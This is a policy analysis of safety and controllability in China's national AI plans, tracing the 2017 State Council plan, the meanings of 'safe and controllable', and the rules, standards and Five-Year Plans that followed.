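# Safety and controllability in China's national AI plans, and the rules that followed

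## How Chinese plans become rules, and what "safe and controllable" means

China governs artificial intelligence through political plans, general laws on data and networks, narrow rules for particular uses, and technical standards. Most accounts start with the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan), which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. The government aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 while keeping the technology's development "safe, reliable, and controllable", as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) puts it. Officials have used the phrase ever since. China Daily (2025) reported that senior officials for cyberspace and law repeated it at an internet conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, when they called for legal "red lines" for AI.

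China has no single AI law. Its regulators prefer to write separate rules, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* calls a "small-incision" approach. These rules cover recommendation algorithms (in force since 2022), synthetic media and generative AI (2023), labels on generated content (2025), and ethics review and AI companions (2026). How much the 2017 promise matters therefore depends on which kind of document repeats it and what "controllable" means in that document.

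### Who issues what

Six bodies are mainly responsible for China's AI plans and rules. The State Council, headed by the premier, runs the government and issues national plans and regulations. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC) passes most national laws between the yearly sessions of the full legislature. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, drafts the Five-Year Plans and supports AI infrastructure. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), under a Communist Party group on cybersecurity, is the main regulator of online services and algorithms. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the AI industry, approves vehicle models and helps to write standards. TC260, a technical committee under the CAC, drafts the national standards for cybersecurity.

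The table sets out the main kinds of document and what follows when someone ignores them.

| Document | Issued by | Example | If someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party decision | Central Committee of the Communist Party | Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Officials answer to the Party; companies face no direct penalty |
| State Council plan | State Council | The 2017 plan | Ministries and local governments answer for missed tasks; companies face no fine |
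| Five-Year Plan | NPC, on a draft from the State Council | 15th plan, 2026 to 2030 | As for a State Council plan |
| Opinions | State Council or ministries | Bank technology opinions, September 2014 | No fine on this basis alone, but a regulator can press the firms it supervises |
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, 2016, amended 2025 | Fines, suspension of business, loss of licences |
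| Administrative regulation | State Council | Network data security regulation, in force January 2025 | Fines and restrictions on business |
| Provisions and measures | CAC, MIIT and other ministries | Algorithm provisions, 2022 | Warnings, orders to correct, limited fines; heavier penalties need a basis in a law or regulation |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | Standardization Administration | GB 45438-2025, on labels for generated content | The company breaks a binding requirement |
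| Recommended standard (GB/T) | Standardization Administration | GB/T 36630, on "controllable" products | No direct penalty, but regulators refer to it when they judge compliance |

Plans contain no rules that a company could break, but they still matter. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) compared the 2017 plan to a wish list for Santa, with some phrases included only to placate rival departments in a bureaucracy that works by consensus. They also warned against dismissing the plan, because officials spend political capital on such texts and commit considerable resources to them. Both points apply to the stock phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable," which may be a compromise that several departments could sign, each with its own meaning in mind.

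Five-Year Plans work in much the same way. Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst, wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that they shifted long ago from detailed planning to high-level guidance. But in the same collection, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang pointed out that the 15th plan calls for legislation on "intelligent driving" and for "trigger-based regulation", under which the state lets a technology develop and intervenes once concrete risks appear.

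Laws go through a more open process. DigiChina's *The Situation of the Revision of the Cybersecurity Law (Draft)* (2016), a translation of the legislature's own explanation, describes one round of revision. Standing Committee members, local governments, ministries, companies and members of the public sent in comments, and the NPC's Legal Committee proposed new wording in response. That round added sanctions to the draft. Regulators could summon a company's head to discuss security failings and enter violations in the company's credit file. The draft also barred people punished for deliberately harming cybersecurity from key network posts for life.

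Higher-ranking laws do not always set precise duties. In October 2025 the Standing Committee added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. According to Legal 500, it directs the state to support innovation and strengthen risk prevention but sets no detailed obligations for anyone. Ministry measures rank lower but are far more specific. They specify what a provider must file, what it must label and what it must assess before launch. The CAC also enforces rules at this level, and in April 2026 it began a national campaign against failures such as missing filings and labels.

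Guidance can also become rules. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024 and revised a year later, is not binding. But Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, noted that within four months of first publishing it, the committee had drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out, and that some of those standards, on labelling, were in force by autumn 2025. They expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does.

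### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". According to Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, AI safety concerns human control over the technology, while AI security includes matters such as content and cyberattacks. English translators have to choose between the two words, and their choice affects how readers understand the text.

The English text of the 2017 plan refers to "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI development and, some pages later, to "secure and controllable" applications. The Chinese uses *anquan* in both places, but an English reader will probably think of accidents in the first passage and of hackers or foreign suppliers in the second. The translated note on the Cybersecurity Law also renders one Chinese phrase in two ways. The Chinese original, printed below the translation, uses 安全可信 (*anquan kexin*) both for the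 network products that commenters wanted the law to promote and for those in the clause the committee added. The translation calls the first "secure and reliable" and the second "secure and trustworthy", which wrongly suggests that the committee changed the request.

Some translators use two English words for the Chinese word *anquan*. The English version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* refers to "safety and security risks". Others choose one word that fits only part of the text. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's white paper has "AI Security" in the title, but the paper's history of AI *anquan* runs from Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics to the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The paper also discusses AI tools for monitoring public opinion online, as a contribution to national security.

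In July 2024, the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, adopted a clause on AI. The official English version is a call to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) translates it more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The difference matters because "regulation" suggests rules and someone to enforce them, while "oversight" could mean little more than watching.

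### Controllable by whom

*Kekong* (可控) means "controllable", and the word leaves open who does the controlling. Chinese documents use it in at least three ways.

The oldest meaning concerns national control over technology and its supply. The set phrase for this is 自主可控 (*zizhu kekong*), roughly "independent and controllable". In *Independence and controllability of big data security*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015) described it as a national weakness that China's information infrastructure was not independent and controllable enough.

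Regulators applied this meaning to banks first. In September 2014 the China Banking Regulatory Commission, together with the NDRC, MIIT and the science ministry, issued opinions on "secure and controllable" (安全可控) information technology. KPMG's *Cyber Security and the Impact on Banks in China* (2015) describes the requirements. Banks had to raise the share of such technology by at least 15 per cent a year from 2015, reach 75 per cent by 2019, and spend at least 5 per cent of their technology budgets on research into it. A product counted as "controllable" only if the bank had command of the know-how behind it and was protected against a supplier cutting off maintenance or upgrades. A second circular, in December, sorted bank equipment into 10 categories and 68 subcategories, each with its own requirements. Foreign vendors could comply by sharing intellectual property through joint ventures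 or joint research with Chinese firms.

Schaub (2015), a lawyer at King & Wood Mallesons, traced the bank technology rules in part to Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, which had shown Beijing how exposed its banks were through foreign vendors. Regulators suspended the rules in April 2015 after banks objected. The Star's *China suspends bank technology rules that sparked backlash* (2015) reported that the rules would in effect have replaced foreign products with domestic ones. According to one comment in Gulf Times' *China suspends new bank tech rules after backlash*, the banks, and not necessarily the regulator, would have been responsible if domestic equipment failed. A CAC official told foreign trade associations that parts of the guidelines did not fit national principles. USITO's *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended* names only the December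 circular as suspended.

The episode shows how much force a document of low legal rank can have. The banks treated the targets as requirements because the body that issued them also supervised the banks.

Three years later the government published a milder definition. The Standardization Administration of China's *Controllability Evaluation Index for Security of Information Technology Products* (2018), a recommended standard, breaks 安全可控 into three rights of the user. Users control their own data, and suppliers may not take it without permission. Users control the product, and suppliers may not manipulate it over the network. Users can also choose among products, so suppliers may not exploit dependence by forcing updates or cutting off supply. None of these rights depends on nationality, and under the standard, evaluation should be non-discriminatory. Concern about foreign suppliers persists,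 however. In DigiChina's 2026 forum, the economist Martin Chorzempa described the 15th Five-Year Plan as seeking "self-reliant, controllable" inputs for AI that do not depend on the United States.

A second meaning, closer to an engineer's sense of control, is that the people running a particular system can see what it is doing and stop it. This can be tested. The typical phrase is 熔断机制 (*rongduan jizhi*), "circuit-breaker mechanism", which Chinese readers also know from trading halts on the stock exchange. Sheehan and Singer found that the measures TC260's revised framework proposes for extreme situations include circuit breakers and "one-click control".

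The third and broadest meaning is that humans keep control of AI itself (处于人类控制之下, "under human control"). An expert committee of the science ministry included a version of this idea in its 2021 ethical norms. Xi Jinping included the idea in his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, which, as Sheehan observed, gave it the top leadership's endorsement.

A system can be controllable in one sense but not another. A foreign-made system that operators can reliably shut down is controllable in the engineering sense but fails the test of national independence. A model built entirely in China, on Chinese chips, could pass that test and still be impossible to stop once it misbehaves.

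### Political control or technical safety

Analysts disagree about what the phrase mainly expresses when Chinese leaders apply it to AI.

The case for reading "safe and controllable" as political control is strongest in the rules that companies have to meet. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined a standard for generative AI published in March 2025 in the name of AI *anquan*. The standard lists 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", which include undermining national unity. Sample test questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standard, give the idea of a democratisation process in Taiwan as an example of undermining national unity. The researcher then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two named none and praised government policy, while the third named some but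 used similar language. One question to three models is weak evidence, and the sample questions are a supplement to the standard rather than part of it, but both support the political reading.

The statutes support this reading too. Article 3 of the amended Cybersecurity Law (translated into Japanese in JETRO's *中華人民共和国サイバーセキュリティ法*, 2026) puts all cybersecurity work under the leadership of the Communist Party and the "overall national security outlook", Xi's doctrine that the security of the political system comes first. Article 3 of the State Council's regulation on network data, *网络数据安全管理条例* (2024), does the same. Sheehan judged that for years, when Chinese leaders spoke of safe, reliable and controllable AI, they meant national security and sovereign control rather than the technical safety of the systems, though he thinks Chinese views have since changed.

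The best evidence on the other side is the placement of the 2024 plenum clause. The Party put AI *anquan* in a subsection on public security, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, and dealt with generated content in a separate section. Sheehan concluded that the clause refers to large-scale threats to the public, not chatbot output. An interview published by China Media Project itself makes the same point. The follow-up was less clear. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms but not runaway systems, while an article in the *People's Daily* called for the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models".

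Some Chinese experts now give the stock phrase a technical meaning. China Daily reported that Hong Yanqing, a professor of cybersecurity at the Beijing Institute of Technology, said in a comment on the 2025 revision of TC260's framework that keeping AI safe, reliable and controllable means guarding against runaway risks to human survival. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many similar statements, including a warning about human extinction that the scientist Yi Zeng gave to the UN Security Council. These statements show what influential people think, but they do not bind companies.

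A single document may cover several meanings of the phrase, so neither side can treat its own as the only one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated an earlier Chinese standard for generative AI and found that it lists algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information alongside guidelines for answering questions about China's political system. The standard also has a clause on the supply-chain security of hardware, the same concern raised earlier in banking.

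The meanings differ in legal force. According to Sheehan and Singer, up to late 2025 control over politically sensitive content had been the core driver of China's binding AI rules, while human control appeared mainly in declarations and voluntary frameworks. That has begun to change. The ethics review measures in force since March 2026 identify highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings as work that may need outside expert review. The two aims also overlap more than the dispute suggests because, as Sheehan and Singer point out, an AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control.

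## The 2017 plan: what it promised on risk, law and control

The 2017 plan is mainly a programme for research and industry. It addresses safety in a paragraph on risk near the beginning, a line about rules under each of three target dates, and part of a late chapter called "guarantee measures". These passages were nevertheless new. In May 2016 the NDRC, MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Science and Technology had issued an AI plan for the years to 2018, available in English as CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. It covers standards for cybersecurity and privacy and the safe operation of drones, but has no section on law, ethics or the risks of AI. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) identified the 2017 plan as the first in which the Chinese government outlined measures for AI safety.

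The idea for the plan came from scientists. Li Meng, a vice minister of science and technology, gave this account at a State Council Information Office briefing the day after publication (国务院新闻办, 2017). In July 2016, he said, Xu Kuangdi and other members of China's national academies proposed a major AI research programme, and the leadership quickly agreed. The science ministry, the NDRC and the Chinese Academy of Engineering then drafted the plan under Vice-Premier Liu Yandong, with help from several hundred experts. Four months before the proposal, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. According to Ding, two professors who advised on the plan called the win a "Sputnik moment". Scientists and planning officials were in charge of the plan, which probably helps explain why research and industry fill most of the text.

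### The risks the drafters saw

The 2017 plan described AI as a disruptive technology that could change the structure of employment, violate personal privacy, challenge the norms of international relations, and disturb law and social ethics. It predicted far-reaching effects on government, economic security, social stability and global governance. DigiChina's English translation has "legal and social theories" where the State Council's Chinese text has 法律与社会伦理, "law and social ethics". The mistranslation matters because the plan later treats social ethics as its main long-term concern.

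Most of these are effects of AI that works as intended. A factory robot that works well puts people out of work, and an accurate face-recognition system threatens privacy more than a poor one. The diagnosis does not mention accidents or systems that people can no longer stop. The plan comes closest to mentioning such systems in a passage on international cooperation, which lists "robot alienation" (机器人异化) among the problems that countries share but does not define the phrase. The drafters may have been thinking of machines that turn against their makers, since alienation in philosophy can mean that something people have made becomes a power over them.

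The paragraph on risk follows three that present AI as a field of international competition, an engine of growth and a way to improve public services. The sentence containing the phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable" opens with "While vigorously developing AI". The plan attaches safety as a condition to a policy of rapid development, and never suggests that a risk might be a reason to slow down.

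### Targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

The State Council set goals for rules alongside goals for technology and industry.

| By | Rules and safety | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Initial ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Initial laws, regulations, ethical norms and policy system; capabilities for AI security assessment and control | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
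| 2030 | More complete laws, regulations, ethical norms and policy system | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The industrial targets are easy to check, at least roughly. Ding compared the first of them with a market estimate of about 15 billion yuan for 2017 and found that the core industry would have to grow tenfold in three years, though he warned that the line between core and related industries is fuzzy. The targets for rules are much harder to check because the drafters did not list the laws they wanted or the areas to cover first. Ding noted that they gave "no further specifics". The government could have met the 2020 goal with one ethical code and a few ministry rules.

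The 2025 goal is the most interesting of the three because it concerns what the state can do as well as what it has written down. A government can pass a law on AI without having anyone able to examine a model. The goal's word for "control" is 管控 (*guankong*), "management and control", which usually describes something that authorities do, whereas 可控 in "safe and controllable" describes the technology. The goal is therefore clearer than the stock phrase that the government is to control AI. The drafters did not set a level that the state's capabilities should reach, or mention them again under 2030.

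### Liability, ethics and early safety law

The "guarantee measures" fall into six groups. Most of the safety commitments are in the group on law and ethics and the group on supervision. The other four cover tax breaks and public data, standards and patents, worker training, and science education.

The group on law starts with research into civil and criminal responsibility, the protection of privacy and property, and the secure use of information, followed by a "traceability and accountability system". This system would let investigators trace a harmful result to the people or companies behind it and hold them responsible. That requires records, but the plan does not specify what developers should record, how long anyone should keep the records or who could demand to see them.

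The plan also aimed to clarify the rights, duties and responsibilities of the 人工智能法律主体, the "AI legal subject". DigiChina translates this as the "main body of AI", which obscures the term's legal meaning. In Chinese law, a legal subject is a person or organisation that can hold rights and bear duties. The phrase could refer to the people and companies that answer for an AI system, or it could allow the system itself to be treated as a legal subject. If a system could bear liability, its maker might escape some. The plan does not resolve which meaning applies.

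The plan called for early safety rules in two fields, automated driving and service robots, because their use was already fairly well established. The rules were meant to lay "a legal foundation for the rapid application of new technology", and they appear under a heading about laws and norms that "promote the development of AI". Safety and rapid adoption can be compatible, since a company may hesitate to sell a self-driving car until it knows which tests the car must pass and who pays for a crash. But a regulator who has to protect the public and also speed up sales will sometimes have to choose between the two, and the plan offers no guidance on that choice.

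On ethics, the State Council asked for research into AI behaviour, a framework for cooperation between people and machines, and a "multi-level" structure for ethical judgement, which it did not explain. It also asked for a code of ethics and conduct, which in the Chinese text is for the people who develop and design AI products. The English version could be read as a code about the products. The State Council also wanted better assessment of AI's potential harms and benefits, and solutions for emergencies in complex AI scenarios. This last item is one of the few that deals with the possibility of serious failure after a system is in use, but it does not include a duty to report incidents or a power to shut a system down.

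### Standards, supervision and penalties

Technical standards were to follow four principles: security, availability, interoperability and traceability. They would cover cybersecurity, privacy and technical matters such as how systems connect. The government wanted industry associations to develop standards quickly for automated driving and service robots, and hoped Chinese standards would help Chinese products sell abroad.

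The first supervision measure is to study how AI affects national security and the protection of state secrets. The second is to build a mechanism for monitoring AI risks and giving early warning of them. The measures that follow cover general risk assessment and keeping AI development within a "secure and controllable" range.

The plan's most original proposal is a supervision system with two tiers. The English translation is garbled here, but the Chinese clearly gives equal weight to accountability for design and supervision of use. Under the first tier, designers would answer for how they built an algorithm. Under the second, regulators would watch how people used the finished product. Together the tiers would cover the whole process, from algorithm design through product development to application. The arrangement is attractive because designers and users would each have their own duties,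 so neither could excuse harm by blaming the other. The plan calls for supervision to be "open and transparent", but leaves open whether one regulator or several would run the system and whether a product would need approval before launch.

Supervision of this kind depends on tests. The plan provides for continuing evaluation of AI systems, with attention to their complexity, risk, uncertainty, potential economic impact and interpretability (how far people can understand why a system produced a result). It also provides for test methods and indicators, a test platform that serves several fields, and security certification, which the State Council wanted to "promote" but did not make compulsory. The research tasks, much earlier in the plan, include a platform for testing the security of algorithms and basic research towards highly interpretable AI. Both could help a regulator, although the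 drafters listed the interpretability research as a scientific goal and did not connect it with safety.

Finally, the government promised tougher penalties for data abuse, privacy violations and unethical conduct. It also encouraged industry and companies to discipline themselves. The plan does not specify offences or fines.

### Jobs first, social ethics later

Under the supervision measures, the government would concentrate on AI's effects on employment in the near term and on its effects on social ethics in the long term.

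The drafters had economic reasons to give jobs priority. Ding cited a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that machines could take over 51 per cent of work activities in China, a larger volume of work than in any other country. He also expected AI to widen the gaps between rich and poor, city and countryside, and coast and interior. To address these problems, the drafters called for studies of new occupations, lifelong training, and changes to insurance and social assistance, and promised help in finding new work. The Chinese text extends this help to people who have already lost their jobs to AI, whom the English version leaves out.

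The plan gave social ethics the later date without defining the term or explaining the choice. The split also fits awkwardly with the plan's 2020 deadline for the first ethical norms. The best way to reconcile the two is to suppose that the government wanted basic codes soon and expected deeper questions, such as what people should leave to machines, to become pressing as the technology improved. The sentence that makes this split omits privacy, accidents and cyberattacks, but the plan includes measures on all three elsewhere. The sentence therefore indicates the plan's emphasis but is not a full list of the risks it covers.

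### AI as a tool of public order

The State Council listed privacy among the risks of AI, but it also wanted much more surveillance. The opening chapter says AI could grasp "group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and respond to them, and that it would play an irreplaceable role in maintaining social stability. A later chapter calls for police and security products that combine video analysis with biometric identification, and for monitoring platforms for neighbourhood management, criminal investigation and counter-terrorism. Courts were to use AI to collect evidence and analyse cases. Blockchain and AI together would support a new "social credit system" for rating how trustworthy people and companies are.

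The plan describes social stability both as something AI may upset and as something AI will protect, and it uses similar wording for the two. It calls for an intelligent 监测预警与控制 ("monitoring, early warning and control") system for public security and a 监测预警 ("monitoring and early warning") mechanism for AI safety. The state would therefore be in charge of monitoring both the public and the technology.

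The plan promotes military use of AI in command decisions, war-gaming and equipment, and the rapid transfer of civilian advances into defence. The guarantee measures contain no special limits on military or police use. The passage on penalties for privacy violations mentions industry and companies but not government bodies.

This was already under way in 2017. In Creemers and colleagues, the China analyst Elsa Kania reported that the authorities were using facial recognition to track down criminals and dissidents. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, wrote that Meng Jianzhu, then the Party's head of law enforcement, had urged officials in September 2017 to use AI for prediction and warning in "social stability management".

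Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese digital policy, took a milder view. In the same joint analysis as Kania, he argued that the government was mainly concerned with China's own social problems, including the cost of health care for an ageing population, traffic in large cities and the conduct of civil servants. Ding thought that new privacy standards and laws might block some social credit schemes. Both points are fair, and the plan does devote long passages to hospitals, schools and transport. But its privacy measures restrain companies much more clearly than the state. If "controllable" means controllable by the government, the drafters had no contradiction to resolve, though a reader who thinks that people also need protection from the government's own use of AI will see one.

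### Who was to carry it out

The State Council gave overall charge of the plan to a high-level group on reform of the science and technology system. The group would decide major questions, supervise the ministries and promote legislation on AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology would run the main research programme and house an office to carry out the plan. A strategic advisory committee would give expert advice.

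These bodies were soon set up. Triolo and Goodrich reported that 15 other agencies joined the science ministry in the implementation office, and that three military organisations had seats there. They listed 27 members of the advisory committee, led by the engineer Pan Yunhe. Most were scientists and engineers, and five came from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, the speech-recognition firm iFlytek and the chip designer Horizon Robotics. The members' listed specialities range from immunology to farming but do not include law or ethics. The implementation office later filled part of this gap by creating a national committee on AI governance, which the plan had not mentioned.

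The choice of the science ministry was partly political. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, writing in Creemers and colleagues, described the ministry as losing influence and the plan as a way for science officials to stay relevant. Ding pointed out that the 2016 plan had assigned four agencies to advance AI, while the new one omitted the NDRC, MIIT and the CAC. The omission of the CAC matters most for safety. Triolo and Goodrich expected the CAC to concentrate on law, regulation and standards for AI, so the agency most likely to write binding rules had no assigned role in the plan that called for them. MIIT issued its own action plan for 2018 to 2020, which DigiChina translated.

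Like any State Council plan, this one put no duties on companies, and it did not clearly assign several of its safety measures to any part of government. The high-level group was responsible for legislation, but the drafters did not say which ministry should build the early-warning mechanism, run the two-tier supervision system or punish data abuse. Many of these sentences have no subject, which is normal in Chinese official prose and can help drafters avoid choosing between rival ministries. The final chapter requires officials to divide up the tasks later, name the responsible units, set schedules, and hold annual and mid-term reviews.

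The plan also spread money unevenly. Its chapter on resources directs public funds to basic research, key technologies, commercial use, research bases and demonstration projects. It gives no sums and lists no funding for inspectors or regulators. Safety work could draw on this money where it counted as research. The algorithm-testing platform would qualify, as would the main research programme's planned studies of AI's economic and social effects.

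### What analysts made of it

At first most attention went to the goal of world leadership. Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) quoted Wang Zhigang, another vice minister of science and technology, who presented the plan as a major step towards making China a global leader in science and technology. American readers took the plan as a challenge. MacroPolo's *How China’s Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018) reported that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, cited it as proof that China threatened to overtake the United States, and that senior military officers and AI entrepreneurs spoke of a new "space race".

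Creemers objected early to this kind of comparison, because the American moon programme had one simple objective, whereas the Chinese plan had many and gave little idea of how to reach them except by spending money (Creemers and colleagues). Ding then pointed out that Chinese AI policy began before the plan, contrary to a common assumption. Local governments and companies were already making their own plans, and a month earlier the city of Tianjin had announced a fund of 5 billion dollars. Ding also pointed out that ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments all pursued their own interests, although China was commonly assumed to act as a single unit. A promise in the plan therefore did not prove that all of them wanted to keep it.

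The commitments on risk drew less comment, most of it favourable. Triolo and Webster called the recognition that AI needs legal and ethical principles "uncommonly foresighted", though they expected Chinese rules to reflect China's own system of government. Ding was more reserved, finding little Chinese involvement in international work on AI safety. Of more than 150 people at a 2017 conference on beneficial AI in Asilomar, California, only one worked at a Chinese institution. But he also found a real debate inside China. A book from Tencent's research institute called for "strong regulations", while at a seminar in November 2017 the dean of Tsinghua University's law school argued that people should embrace AI and not worry too much about it.

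These judgements are compatible, because the drafters foresaw many of the subjects regulators would have to address but decided very little about any of them. Triolo and Goodrich wondered whether the whole plan might fade away, as they thought earlier campaigns on "big data" and "the internet of things" had.

Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe control and growth as competing imperatives that have shaped Chinese AI policy since 2017. In their account, the policy moves in cycles that depend on how China sees its technological capabilities and economic position. The 2017 plan contains both imperatives, along with an admission that China lagged behind developed countries in basic theory, algorithms and high-end chips. If Singer and Sheehan are right, how seriously officials took the plan's safety commitments would depend on how far behind they thought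 China was.

### The safety commitments

The plan contains fourteen commitments that bear on safety:

1. Rules in stages: initial ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas by 2020, an initial system that includes laws by 2025, and a more complete one by 2030.
2. Capabilities for AI security assessment and control by 2025.
3. Research on civil and criminal responsibility, and clear rights and duties for the "AI legal subject".
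4. A traceability and accountability system.
5. Early safety rules for automated driving and service robots.
6. A code of ethics and conduct for people who develop and design AI products, and better assessment of potential harms and benefits.
7. Solutions for emergencies in complex AI scenarios.
8. Technical standards, including standards for cybersecurity and privacy.
9. Monitoring and early warning of AI risks, and research on AI's effects on national security.
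10. Two-tier supervision, with equal weight on accountability for design and supervision of use.
11. Test methods, a shared test platform and security certification.
12. Tougher penalties for data abuse, privacy violations and unethical conduct.
13. Training and help in finding new work for people whose jobs AI changes or removes.
14. International cooperation on AI laws and rules, and on shared problems such as "robot alienation".

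## From ethical principles to the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030

Experts were the first to work on the 2017 plan's safety commitments. In June 2019 the science ministry's national committee on AI governance published eight principles for "responsible AI". Under the fifth, "safe and controllable", AI systems should become steadily more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and in time open to audit, supervision and tracing. Controllability here is an engineering property that developers can increase by degrees. The committee also wanted capabilities for AI security assessment and control, which the 2017 plan had already set as a goal for 2025. Under the eighth, "agile governance", the principles should apply throughout a product's life, and research should continue into the potential risks of more advanced AI.

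The same committee's ethical norms of September 2021 base controllability on people's freedom to refuse an AI service, and to leave an interaction with AI or stop an AI system at any time, so that AI is "always under human control". The norms do not specify who has the right to stop which systems. Read literally, they would let any passenger stop a driverless train, which the committee is unlikely to have intended. Neither document carries penalties.

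Ethics review gave some of these ideas a procedure. In March 2022 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council named AI, along with the life sciences and medicine, as a priority field for research ethics. Ten government bodies led by the science ministry followed with trial measures, in force from December 2023. An organisation in these fields whose research touches on ethically sensitive matters must set up an ethics committee, which has to approve the work before it starts. For the riskiest work, outside experts then check the committee's decision. Three kinds of AI work are on that list:

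- human-machine systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision systems in settings with risks to safety or health

The list covers political control as well as technical safety. These rules, like the separate AI measures that followed in March 2026, are binding, but they rely heavily on committees that the organisations themselves appoint.

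National planners moved more slowly. The 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, mentioned AI only six times, by Martin Chorzempa's count in DigiChina's forum. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China, identifies one brief reference to safety in the 14th plan, a call to speed up "AI safety technology innovation". In the Chinese text, the phrase appears in a passage on cybersecurity, just before a line on making the cybersecurity industry more competitive. The planners may have had AI tools for defending networks in mind as much as the safety of AI itself.

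### The Party leadership takes up the subject

The resolution of the Party's Third Plenum in July 2024, a top-level document, included a clause on an oversight system for AI safety. The CPC Central Committee (2024) adopted the resolution on 18 July and published it three days later. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) concluded that AI safety had "moved rapidly up the Party's agenda", and noted that members of the Politburo, the Party's top policy body, had recently acknowledged that AI could have disastrous effects on humanity. But the clause is very short, and the resolution has more than 300 reform measures and few specifics. Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum’s Resolution on Reforms* (2024) gives the clause a single line.

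The Party undertook to finish all the reform tasks in the resolution by 2029, the 80th anniversary of the People's Republic, according to *Resolution on Further Deepening Reform Comprehensively to Advance Chinese Modernization*, a Wikipedia article. In principle, China should therefore have its AI oversight system by that year. But the clause does not specify what a finished system would include, so officials could cite almost any set of rules as proof that they had met the deadline.

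Xi Jinping went further on 25 April 2025, at a Politburo study session on AI. These sessions combine a lecture by an outside expert with a speech by Xi. The Politburo had already held one on AI in October 2018, and Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025) noted that no other topic in science and technology had been the subject of two. According to Xinhua's official account, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for faster work on laws, policies and ethical rules, and for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

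ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, judged this much more specific than previous policy statements. That is true of the 2024 clause and Xi's earlier remarks, but less so of the 2017 plan, in which the State Council had already asked for monitoring and early warning of AI risks and for solutions to emergencies. The change in 2025 was mainly that Xi, rather than the State Council, was speaking. AI Safety in China similarly wrote that the themes were not new, but that the session sent a strong signal that the top leadership was paying closer attention.

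Xi spent most of the speech on catching up and getting ahead. He wanted breakthroughs in chips and basic software, more computing power, and AI throughout industry. He used "controllable" in two of its senses. He wanted hardware and software to be independent and controllable (自主可控), and AI itself to be safe, reliable and controllable. The first aim came with a programme of research, industrial policy and public money. For the second, he named the systems China should build but gave no details.

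### AI Plus: dates for adoption, none for safety

Four months later, the State Council turned the leadership's economic aims into a national programme. Its *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), a set of opinions published on 26 August, promotes the use of AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It sets a target "penetration rate" for smart devices and AI agents of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035, China should be a fully "intelligent" economy and society. The NDRC coordinates the work.

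The State Council did not explain what the percentages are a share of. Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, a commentary for the research institute MERICS, treats them as aspirations that show officials and companies where to direct their efforts. Local officials can still learn from the State Council's document that the government wants rapid adoption, and roughly how much.

The last two of the fourteen points cover safety, and they set no dates. The State Council wanted to improve laws, ethical codes, security assessments and the filing of AI systems with regulators. It named three technical problems: models whose workings people cannot inspect ("black boxes"), hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic bias. It also repeated Xi's three systems from April almost unchanged. It called for an "inclusive and prudent" approach, a common Chinese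 formula for giving a new industry room to grow before regulating it closely. In another point, it called for more tolerance of trial and error in AI applications.

The order of events reflects these priorities. The 70 per cent target for AI agents dates from August 2025. The cyberspace regulator's joint guidelines for agents came nine months later, in May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report.

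### What the 15th Five-Year Plan contains

The national legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026, and the government published it the next day, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The plan's main passage on AI safety is a section of Chapter 14, in the part on "Digital China", between sections on data markets and international digital cooperation. The 2024 resolution grouped AI safety with food safety and biosecurity, whereas the plan treats it as one of the conditions for a healthy digital economy.

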